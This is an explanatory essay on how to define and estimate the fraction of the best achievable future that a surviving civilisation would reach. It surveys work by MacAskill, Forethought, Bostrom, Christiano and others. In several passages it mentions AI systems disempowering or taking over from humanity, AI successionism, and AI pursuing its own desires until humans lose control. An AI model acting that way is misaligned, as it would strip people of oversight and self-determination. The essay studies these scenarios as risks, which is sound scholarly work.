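# How much of the best achievable future would a surviving civilisation reach? Defining and estimating the fraction

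## The question and where it came from

The fraction of achievable value attained measures how good the long-run future will be if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys the long-term future's value. It compares the future people should expect with the best one they could realistically reach. A fraction of 1 means the best achievable future, and 0 means a future worth no more than extinction. Researchers who study the long-term future want an estimate because it bears on whether to work on preventing catastrophes or on improving the futures in which none happens.

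Humanity could avoid catastrophe and still end up in very different futures. In one, people a few centuries from now are rich, healthy and at peace, but digital minds capable of feeling do most of the work, and the law treats them as software that their owners can copy, alter or delete as they please. In another, a hundred billion free and happy people live in and around our solar system, and humans, animals and digital minds suffer very little. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, uses this second future as a test case and calls it "common-sense utopia". Humanity survives in both futures, so anyone who asks only about survival will rate them equally. Most people would still say that common-sense utopia is much better, but saying how much better requires a way to measure the value of a future.

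### Putting numbers on futures

Decision theorists compare risky options by their expected value: the average of the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.1. The expected value is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

The figure of 0.45 is the value of the gamble, not of either outcome. Someone can use it to rank the gamble against other options, such as a guaranteed 0.4.

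MacAskill and Moorhouse get the 0.8 and the 0.1 by running the reasoning in reverse. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future, one in which things go exceptionally well, at 1. To value any other future, they ask what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be exactly as good as having that other future for certain. If the break-even chance is 30%, the other future is worth 0.3. Someone who puts the break-even chance at 10% for the world of owned digital minds and 40% for common-sense utopia thinks common-sense utopia is four times as good.

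Defining the numbers this way has uncomfortable consequences. A person who rates a future below 0.5 must believe that a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than the certainty of the future they rated. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept claims like this about many futures that sound wonderful, though they admit that the view did not seem intuitively obvious to them. They add that someone can think the gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

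Equal steps on the scale also count equally, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth as much as moving from 0 to 0.1. MacAskill makes this point in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post with which he and the research group Forethought launched the essays.

### Survival and flourishing

Extinction is the most familiar existential catastrophe, but humanity can survive others. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives the example of an AI system that disempowers humanity and builds a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas.

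A non-catastrophic trajectory is a course of events in which advanced AI arrives and nothing of this kind follows. The term covers both of the futures described at the start, as well as worlds much worse than the first or better than the second.

Two quantities then describe the prospects. Survival (S) is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. The fraction attained (F) is the expected value of the future if none does, as a share of the value of a best feasible future. MacAskill's name for F is "Flourishing". Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a technical supplement to the essays, shows how the two fit together. The expected value of the whole future is

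S × (value if no catastrophe) + (1 − S) × (value if catastrophe)

A catastrophe by definition leaves almost nothing of value, so the second term is close to zero and the total is roughly S × F.

A civilisation that survives this century might perish in a later one, and F strictly describes futures in which it survives the later centuries too. Forethought simplifies the formula by leaving out the chance of later survival, on the assumption that nobody alive now can change it. Including that chance would then reduce the value of every option by the same proportion, without changing their ranking.

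Published guesses about S are fairly easy to find. MacAskill's launch post cites two estimates of the risk of extinction this century, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for total existential risk, which is the closest to what S measures because the other two leave out catastrophes that people survive.

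MacAskill suggests that F is less than 10% and that the chance of survival, S, is above 80%. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the future's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, which is 0.92 short of the maximum. Of that shortfall, 0.2 comes from the chance of catastrophe and 0.72 from futures in which humanity survives but falls well short of its potential. The split depends heavily on S. If S is only 0.2 and F is unchanged, catastrophe contributes 0.8 to the shortfall and disappointing survival contributes 0.18.

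### Why anyone asks about the far future

Most people who work on this question are longtermists, who think that influencing the long-run future for the better is a key moral priority. They argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there could be enormously many of them, and that actions today can affect their lives. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that humanity could in principle reach roughly 10²² star systems. If even a small part of that potential is realised, nearly all the value at stake lies well beyond this century, and a few percentage points of F are worth more than everything that has happened so far.

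Estimating F has practical use only if some of today's choices have effects that last into the far future. Whether any do is a large part of the dispute. If the effects of everything done today fade, nobody can steer events that far away.

The question rests on fewer ethical assumptions than it may seem to. MacAskill notes that one can care how good the future is without thinking that only outcomes matter in deciding how to act. The question also does not require objective moral facts. A reader who doubts that there are any can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would hold after ideal reflection.

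### How the question developed

For some time the discussion was almost entirely about S. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its vocabulary in *Existential Risks*, which classified risks by their reach and severity and called only those that were both global and terminal "existential". A terminal outcome might be death or a lifetime in prison for a single person, or genocide for a people. Bostrom later argued in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four". His rule of thumb, Maxipok, extends the advice to anyone acting out of impartial concern.

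This advice reflects a view about F, though Bostrom did not put it in those terms. He suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would over time approach the best possible course. If so, F is close to 1 for almost any civilisation that survives in decent shape, and there is little to gain by trying to raise it. He acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful when they are spread across the range between.

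*Why might the future be good?*, a 2013 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was an early attempt to examine what happens in futures where civilisation survives. It gives two stories of how the future could turn out well. In one, people pursue their own interests and bargain with each other, which produces a world that is good to live in. In the other, some people have altruistic values and deliberately use their influence to make the world good. Christiano thought the second story mattered more, and he based his argument on natural selection. Parents pass on their values unreliably, but a generation that could design its successors, as the builders of machine intelligence might, could pass on its values intact. Influence would then accumulate with those who care most about distant outcomes, because they save and plan for them while others spend early. This selection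 favours patient preferences, which Christiano expected to be mostly altruistic.

He also expected that, with successful bargaining, a mixture of humanity's long-term values would produce a world perhaps 10 times worse than his own values would, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He was comparing the mixture with a world run on his own values, not with a best feasible future, so this is not quite an estimate of F. But it is close to MacAskill's later figure, and the two drew opposite conclusions. Christiano called a factor of 10 a modest loss. He expected altruism to gain influence anyway, so he worried more about keeping the future free of disruption. MacAskill takes a similar figure as a reason to work on the quality of surviving futures.

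One of Christiano's readers questioned the weakest part of his argument, its assumptions that people will manage to build systems with stable, altruistic values before competition or drift changes those values, and that such systems can compete with rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence and that his essay had not dealt with this. He still expected people to handle the problem, with a probability between 50% and 90%.

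MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) popularised the distinction between two ways of helping future generations: ensuring that civilisation survives, which adds to the quantity of future life, and changing its trajectory, which improves the quality. MacAskill argues that moral progress has been more contingent than people assume, and that the abolition of slavery, for instance, may not have been inevitable. He also concludes that the future will probably be good on balance, but a future can be good on balance and still be worth only 0.01 of the best achievable one.

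*Better Futures*, published in August 2025, addresses that gap. MacAskill illustrates it with Cockaigne, the medieval myth of a land of plenty where nobody grows old and there is as much food and sex as anyone wants. A medieval peasant might take a rich country today for Cockaigne, yet rich countries are far from perfect. Common-sense utopia could likewise fall far short of the best feasible future. In the two essays they wrote together, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best feasible one and that future people are unlikely to home in on it. MacAskill also thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, which could make it hard to measure anything against them. The essays therefore examine what could go wrong according to many different moral views, without describing the ideal.

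The January 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Existential Risk*, returns to Bostrom and argues against the view that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, partly because different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If some groups use their share superbly and others waste theirs, the total can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This seems a good reason to estimate F rather than assume it, although it does not by itself make F low.

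### Why AI makes the question pressing

Advanced AI could make a civilisation very rich very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it might drive industrial expansion fast enough for settlement of other star systems to begin within years or decades, and in the first period of settlement humanity would claim essentially all the resources it will ever have. A civilisation that rich could build something close to a best feasible future, but it might not want to.

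AI could also make early choices permanent. A lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the development of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what human minds can do, as a likely lock-in. Decisions about world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of space could follow soon afterwards and last just as long.

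Evidence from late 2026 suggests that there may not be much time to think these decisions over. On 5 November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one of the leading AI companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, societies will have less time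 to deliberate before making lasting choices.

### The order of the steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching a near-best future to sailing for an uninhabited island. The crew's chances depend on how large and close the island is, on how well the ship can steer towards it, and on whether small boats can get there if the ship does not. The analogy suggests an order of work. If the island is huge, the ship will run into it under almost any captain, and there is no need to study the navigation. If the whole crew steers well, the small boats hardly matter. An estimator therefore proceeds roughly as follows:

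1. Set the scale, by deciding what counts as 0, what counts as 1 and how much loss makes a catastrophe.
2. Choose a value system and score some futures with it. Few people are certain about ethics, so this usually means scoring them with several systems and combining the results.
3. Model how a surviving civilisation loses value when nobody deliberately aims at the best outcome. This gives the size of the island.
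4. Judge whether the people who hold power will come to agree on what is good, and whether they will act on it.
5. If only some of them do, judge how much of the remaining loss they can recover by trading with everyone else.
6. Allow for lock-in, which could fix the outcome before agreement or trade has had time to work.
7. Combine the results into a value for F, check it against published estimates, and set it beside S to see where effort would do the most good.

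## Setting the scale: what counts as nothing, as everything and as a catastrophe

The fraction F depends on what an estimator puts at the bottom and top of the scale, and on which futures count as catastrophes and so drop out of the average. Two people who agree on how likely and how good every future is can therefore still report very different values of F.

### Measuring value with gambles

The value scale puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) describes a gamble that yields the best feasible future with some probability and extinction otherwise. A future's value is the probability at which this gamble is as good as getting that future for certain.

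The Celsius scale also rests on two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water. Choosing other points would change every reading, but a rise of 10 degrees would still be twice a rise of 5. Likewise, moving the fixed points of the value scale never changes which gambles are better, but it does change fractions. Water at 20°C is not twice as hot as water at 10°C, because the Celsius zero is a convention. For the same reason, "10% of the best" means little until someone says what zero is.

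The method works for any moral view whose ranking of prospects meets four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
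- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 10% chance of A is better than a 10% chance of B, provided the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

Each of these assumptions conflicts with some serious moral views. People who think that some goods are too different to compare reject completeness. They might hold that a future of contemplative religious communities is neither better nor worse than one of scientific exploration, nor equally good, since slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. *No Easy Eutopia* calls completeness a very substantive assumption, though it cites a proof by Erik Carlson that some incomplete views still allow measurement.

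The popular idea that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse is hard to reconcile with transitivity. Compare a world without Ann, a world where Ann is fairly happy and a world where Ann is very happy. If adding Ann is neutral, the world without her is as good as each of the other two, so by transitivity those two are equally good. Yet the world where she is very happy is clearly better than the one where she is fairly happy. Calling the worlds with and without Ann incomparable avoids the contradiction but violates completeness.

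Continuity fails on views that give some evils absolute priority. Suppose no amount of happiness can make up for one person's torture. Then any gamble with even a tiny chance of torture is worse than extinction, however good the alternative, so no finite negative number can represent a future that contains torture. Ignoring very small probabilities also breaks continuity. Someone who treats every chance below one in a million as zero will find no break-even chance for a future whose value should be one-billionth.

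Independence conflicts with some kinds of caution. A person might prefer a guarantee of common-sense utopia to a 50% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The same person might prefer a 0.5% chance of the best feasible future to a 1% chance of common-sense utopia, again with extinction otherwise. Many people find both choices sensible, but no single pair of values for the two futures fits both. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) lists risk aversion, aversion to ambiguous odds and a refusal to chase tiny probabilities among the ways to resist the usual case for reducing existential risk. Each of these attitudes also makes F harder to define.

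Some people deny that outcomes can be good or bad impartially, as opposed to good or bad for someone, so they have no ranking to put numbers on. For them, and for anyone whose view badly breaks one of the four conditions, an estimator may be able to offer only a rough ordering of futures.

### Choosing zero and one

*No Easy Eutopia* defines zero as an outcome in which the human population falls to nothing and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Forethought's technical supplement, by MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell, sets zero at the extinction of all Earth-originating life. A pandemic that killed every human but spared other animals would therefore rank above zero on the supplement's scale, because another species might build a civilisation while Earth is still habitable. On the scale in *No Easy Eutopia*, whether the pandemic ranks above zero depends on whether a species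 that evolves millions of years later counts as a successor.

Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be bad in itself. Humans might evolve into another species, or give way to artificial minds with the intelligence and capacity for welfare that make humans matter. She therefore focuses on the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She then defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition leaves out the pleasures of distant aliens who will never meet us, and because it measures a difference between two outcomes, it doesn't require anyone to specify what would make the universe as a whole worth zero.

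Moving zero changes the fraction. Suppose that human extinction would leave a prospect worth 0.03 on a scale where a lifeless Earth is 0. A future worth 0.1 on that scale becomes

(0.1 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.07

on a scale where human extinction is 0.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set the value of 1 at the 99.99th percentile of futures, so only one future in 10,000 turns out better and scores above 1. The best future that physics allows would be harder to use as the top of the scale, because nobody knows what it is, and on some moral views there may be no best future. It would also count as losses things that a civilisation never had a realistic chance of getting.

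A percentile depends on a probability distribution, and people disagree about probabilities. *No Easy Eutopia* uses the distribution of a hypothetical observer who is much better informed than we are but still cannot predict chaotic processes. This prevents an uninformed optimist from setting the top of the scale wherever they like, but nobody knows the observer's distribution, so estimators must guess at it.

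Defining the best feasible future by a percentile also means that F can rise when a civilisation's prospects get worse. Suppose that a surviving civilisation has a 2% chance of a future worth 1,000 units and otherwise gets one worth 10. The best feasible future is worth 1,000, the expected value is 29.8, and F is about 0.03. If the chance of the great future then drops to 1 in 20,000, it is too rare to affect the 99.99th percentile, so the best feasible future is worth only 10. The expected value falls by two-thirds to 10.05, but F rises to just over 1. Forethought deals with a similar problem by fixing the best feasible future in advance and using the same one before and after an action. The same precaution makes sense when comparing estimates from different times or people, especially if value is a product of several factors, since even a best feasible future can then fall well short of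 the maximum.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures deserve negative numbers. To find the number for a terrible future, an estimator can put it in the gamble and ask when the gamble is as good as extinction. If an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of the terrible one are together exactly as good as extinction, the terrible future has the value −4, because

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0

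Futures like this can have a large effect on F even when they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 2% chance, given survival, of a future worth −4, and the other surviving futures have an average value of 0.1. F is then 0.98 × 0.1 − 0.02 × 4, or 0.018. If the chance were slightly above 2.4%, F would be negative, and raising the probability of survival would do harm in expectation.

In MacAskill and Trammell's accounting, the risk of astronomical amounts of suffering lowers F but doesn't change S. They define a catastrophe as an outcome close to zero, so a civilisation whose future is at −4 has "survived". This can surprise people who think of vast suffering as the worst existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive overall, and there is little about negative futures in the rest of the series. Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that they left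 such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them thinks negative futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. Estimates that leave these futures out will overestimate F.

### Where catastrophe begins

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is extinction, and Thorstad uses it in his models partly to keep them manageable. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives a counterexample in which a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though humanity lost most of its potential when the regime took power.

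Bostrom's definition covers this case because, as well as premature extinction, it includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of Earth-originating intelligent life's potential for desirable development. But if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear whether the loss is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, if the regime takes over and its subjects later lose their last chance of escape, each event is an existential catastrophe.

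Greaves reaches a similar view by asking what "potential" could mean. It could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow leaves the best future possible, and its arrival is surely a catastrophe. Once probabilities come in, she thinks, talk of potential amounts to talk of expected value. Her definition, slightly simplified, is that an event is an existential catastrophe if

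V − V_C > α(V − V_X)

Here V is the expected value of the future before the event, V_C is its expected value if the event happens, V_X is its value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once, and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She adds that V_C should reflect what the event causes and not what it reveals. If people discover that their dictatorship is permanent, they will expect far less of the future, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over.

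MacAskill and Trammell set the threshold much closer to zero, counting a future as lost only if its value is between −0.001 and 0.001. They need some margin because, on many views, a future run by misaligned AI would have a little value. If only futures worth exactly zero counted as lost, most of today's work on preventing AI takeover would count as work on F. They admit it is awkward that some AI takeovers and human coups then count as failures to survive while others only lower F. They considered separating human-controlled futures from the rest instead, but found the boundary too blurry.

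To see how much the line matters, take a civilisation with a 10% chance of a future worth 0, a 30% chance of one worth 0.02 and a 60% chance of one worth 0.15. With MacAskill and Trammell's margin, only the future worth 0 is a catastrophe. S is 0.9, and

F = (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.15) / 0.9 ≈ 0.107

If any future worth less than 0.05 counts as a catastrophe, the future worth 0.02 is also one, so S falls to 0.6 and F rises to 0.15. The table applies the other definitions to the same civilisation, whose overall expected value is 0.096. It treats each future as the result of one event that makes that future certain.

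| A future is a catastrophe if it | Cut-off | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| is within 0.1 percentage points of zero | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.107 |
| loses over 90% of expected value | 0.0096 | 0.9 | 0.107 |
| loses over half of expected value | 0.048 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| loses over 90% of the best feasible value | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| loses over half of the best feasible value | 0.5 | 0 | undefined |

The bottom row is an extreme reading of Bostrom's definition, but it shows a difficulty with measuring loss from the best that humanity could have reached. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that failing to achieve some enormous improvement then counts as a catastrophe in itself. If most surviving civilisations reach only a tenth of the best feasible value, nearly all of them have suffered a catastrophe, and F applies to hardly any of them.

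The choice of line also affects which problem looks bigger. The civilisation in the example falls 0.904 short of the best feasible future. Catastrophes account for 0.1, or about 11%, of that shortfall with the line at 0.001, and 0.394, or about 44%, with the line at 0.05, even though the probability and value of each outcome are the same in both cases. The simple product S × F also falls slightly, from 0.096 to 0.09, because it treats catastrophes as worthless and the higher line classes some futures that have value as catastrophes.

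The choice of line would not matter if all futures were close to 0 or close to 1, since any line between the two groups would give the same S and F. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures are not split this way. Anyone publishing an estimate should therefore state the line they used or, better, give the whole spread of futures, as Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger do when they sort outcomes into bins. S and F should also use the same definition of catastrophe. If S counts only extinction and F uses a broader definition, some futures will count as survival in S but be missing from F, and the product will be too high.

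### Subtracting what others would do

If humanity dies out, the stars it would have used may not stay empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans went extinct and most other mammals did not, the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation is more than 50%. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Taking both as exactly 50%, the chance of a replacement is

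0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

If replacements would on average do as well as humans, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. If they would do half as well, the reduction is only 37.5%. MacAskill suggests equality as the natural assumption for someone who doubts that anyone can predict such distant effects, but he expects most readers to think that the replacements would be worse. The probabilities are guesses too, because only one species is known to have developed civilisation.

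The reduction does not apply to AI takeover. An AI system that disempowers humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so humanity's place would already be taken.

MacAskill and Trammell also build aliens into F itself. Let f be the expected value of a surviving humanity's future before anyone considers aliens, and f\* the value of the best feasible future. Let A be the share of humanity's prospective resources that aliens would use if humanity were absent. Forethought's formula rests on three assumptions: humans and aliens split evenly whatever both would have used, they use resources equally well on average, and value is proportional to resources. By taking half of the contested resources, humanity prevents aliens from creating fA/2 of value there. Subtracting this from both the expected and the best feasible value gives

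F = (f − fA/2) / (f\* − fA/2)

With f = 0.1, f\* = 1 and A = 0.5, the amount to subtract is 0.025, so F is 0.075/0.975, or about 0.077. F is below 0.1 because the subtraction removes a quarter of the expected value but only a fortieth of the best.

The formula seems to leave something out. Humanity also loses half of the contested resources to the aliens, so its own contribution shrinks from f to f(1 − A/2). Suppose that A is 1, so that aliens would use everything humanity would have used, and equally well. Humanity's existence should then add nothing, yet the formula still credits it with f/2. Counting both losses gives

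F = f(1 − A) / (f\*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

which is 0.05/0.725, or about 0.069, with the same numbers. This version also agrees with the reasoning behind the 75% guess, which subtracts all of the value that replacements would have created.

An AI that took over and filled space with worthless structures would keep aliens from using some of it, so its effect on the universe's value would be negative. In the example the effect would be −0.025, well outside the margin around zero, and the takeover would absurdly count as survival. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell suggest that when the catastrophe is AI takeover, value should be measured relative to a universe in which non-sentient AI with a valueless goal has spread from Earth. They write that aliens still lower F on this scale. But if the AI would take the same half of the contested resources that humans would, the aliens get the same amount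 either way and their share cancels out. Humanity's expected and best feasible contributions both shrink by a quarter, so F returns to 0.1.

So whether to subtract depends on the alternative to survival. Someone comparing survival with extinction should allow for replacements, but someone comparing it with a takeover by expansionist AI mostly should not. In this example, allowing for replacements lowers F modestly, from 0.1 to about 0.07, and matters less than where the threshold for catastrophe is set.

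### Whether a low fraction is bleak

A future with an F of 0.00001 could still be far better than anything people have known and wonderful to live in, with real joy, freedom and discoveries. But an F that low, or even one of 0.1, can sound like a forecast of misery, which Moorhouse calls a "missing mood" in the way he and MacAskill present their numbers. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he points out that today's world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

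This answers the worry about mood, but small fractions are still hard to accept. If a wonderful future is worth 0.00001, then a 1 in 50,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than getting the wonderful future for certain. Anyone who finds that absurd on reflection should either give the wonderful future a higher value or question the moral theory that produced the figure.

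## Choosing a value system and seeing how it scores the same future

Every score on the value scale depends on a view of what is good. If everyone in a future civilisation were devout and content in the same religion, a believer might score that future at 0.9 and a secular liberal might score it at 0.2. They would also disagree about which future scores 1, so their scores would measure distance from different ideals.

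### Whose values

Someone estimating this fraction can score futures by their own current values, the values they would hold after reflection, the values humanity as a whole would hold after reflection, or a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

Today's values are the easiest to consult, but anyone who scores the future by them has to count every later change in values as a loss, even the improvements. Forethought points out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that the wrong was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A slaveholder estimating F in 1700 would have given a future without slavery a lower score. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks our present values are "no doubt badly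 mistaken in various ways", which is a reason not to score the future by them.

Reflected values avoid this problem, but nobody can look them up. They may also depend on where a person's reflection starts and who guides it. If so, "my values after reflection" doesn't identify a single scale.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "coherent extrapolated volition" to mean roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. His proposal starts by giving every human equal weight. Farm animals and digital minds get no weight of their own, so their interests count only if humans would come to care about them.

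If there is a mind-independent moral truth, all of humanity might reflect carefully and still miss it. F could then be close to zero in a future that every living person endorses. If reflection would lead everyone to the truth, personal reflection, collective reflection and the truth itself would all give the same F. If it wouldn't, an estimate of F means little until the estimator says which values it uses.

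### A human future or a worthy successor

Some people want the future to stay recognisably human, while others would welcome being replaced by something better. Dan Faggella, who runs the research company Emerj, hopes that humanity will build a "worthy successor". According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he means an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and therefore in moral value. In *Martin Rees*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", the British cosmologist describes humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence.

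Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of a future with advanced AI leave little room for human self-determination, and thinks that being well looked after does not make up for losing control. An employee of a large AI lab had told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying.

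Many positions lie between these. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who would hand the world to AI from people who want our species to be replaced by posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves. Torres opposes both. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. They add that if extinction were looming anyway, a successor that could preserve and pass on this value might be useful.

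Mogensen traces the disagreement to people's different reasons for caring about survival. People who want to conserve existing things of value will care whether future beings resemble us mentally and physically, and may count a radically alien posthuman future as one without humanity. People who care about the quality of the values that govern the future can accept any amount of strangeness, as long as our descendants "become alien for the right reasons". Mogensen also imagines a world with no living humans but billions of minds running on computers, which began as scans of human brains and still have much the same psychology. Many people would not regard that as extinction, which suggests that few of us care about the biological species as such.

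The choice affects S as well as F. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of a worthless future, a 50% chance of one that humans run and a 30% chance of one in which the last humans die peacefully and leave the world to brilliant, happy machines. The first person wants a human future. She scores the human-run future at 0.6 and counts the machine future as a catastrophe worth nothing, so for her S is 0.5 and F is 0.6. The second person welcomes successors and scores the machine future at 0.9 and the human-run one at 0.1. For him S is 0.8 and

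F = (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.4

She is more worried about survival and he is more worried about what comes after it, although they agree on every forecast.

*Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that declining to say what has value and letting everyone pursue their own desires would not protect a human future. AI researchers would fulfil their desire to build powerful systems, the systems would then fulfil their own, and humans could lose control of everything without anyone violating their property rights.

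### Common-sense utopia on a linear view

F depends on both whose values an estimator uses and how value grows with resources. Common-sense utopia is a useful test because almost everyone would be delighted with it. Its people are free and happy, can join whatever culture suits them, and bargain instead of going to war. They have restored the natural world, and science continues to advance. Forethought uses the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and freedom are basically enough. On that view, this future is at least mostly great, meaning it scores above 0.5.

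On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. A civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way and went no further would score

1 / 20,000,000,000 = 0.00000000005

Common-sense utopia is much smaller still. If it occupies one star system out of roughly 10²² within reach, it scores at most 10⁻²².

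Because a score of 1 is set at the 99.99th percentile, these figures hold only if at least one surviving future in 10,000 fills most of the reachable galaxies. If no feasible civilisation ever left the Milky Way, an ideal society there would score 1. The figures also depend on Forethought's assumption that nobody else would have used the other galaxies well.

### Putting resources to their best use

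To score high on a linear view, a civilisation must both hold most of the galaxies and use them well. Forethought reasons that on these views each large parcel of resources contributes its value independently of the rest, so some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit, and the best a civilisation can do is repeat it as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If nearly every other arrangement is much worse, a civilisation that hasn't looked for the best one will lose most of the value it could have had.

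This depends on whether value per unit of resource is fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are so much better than the rest that they would account for most of the total value. Forethought notes that wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations are all fat-tailed, and that the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes seems to be as well. For experiences, it quotes Bertrand Russell, who would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy worth ten years of life. Forethought considers both remarks hyperbole. But Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and minds built differently might be capable of far better experiences.

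Forethought cites a survey in which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked people how many times more intense their most intense experience was than their second most intense. Over half said it was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Large cities attract people partly because they are already large, and the value of experiences has no obvious counterpart to this. The health data compare ways of buying the same good, not the worth of different goods. The survey is more directly relevant, but it relies on people's memories, and intensity is only one part of what makes an experience valuable.

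Forethought adds that anyone who is merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have an expected distribution that is. That is correct, but it lowers F less than one might think. Suppose that typical uses are half as good as the best if the tails are thin, and a thousandth as good if they are fat. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should expect a fraction of

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.25

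Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the tails are thin. The calculation sets the top of the scale separately in each case. This fits Forethought's definition of the best feasible future, because the well-informed observer in that definition would presumably know which case was true.

Scale and quality multiply, so a civilisation that takes 70% of the reachable resources and uses them 70% as well as possible scores 0.49, just short of "mostly great". Someone with a linear view might care more about a chance of creating infinite value, or about making deals with distant civilisations, than about anything in our own region of space. Forethought mentions both possibilities but sets them aside.

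### The trouble with enormous stakes

Linear views have implications that many people find impossible to accept. A civilisation might have to choose between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble's expected score is at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 0.000009, which is nearly 10¹⁷ times the score of common-sense utopia. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny chances of enormous value dominate a choice.

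Forethought notes that someone with a linear view can still think it wrong to take such a gamble. But this doesn't change F, and common-sense utopia still scores 10⁻²².

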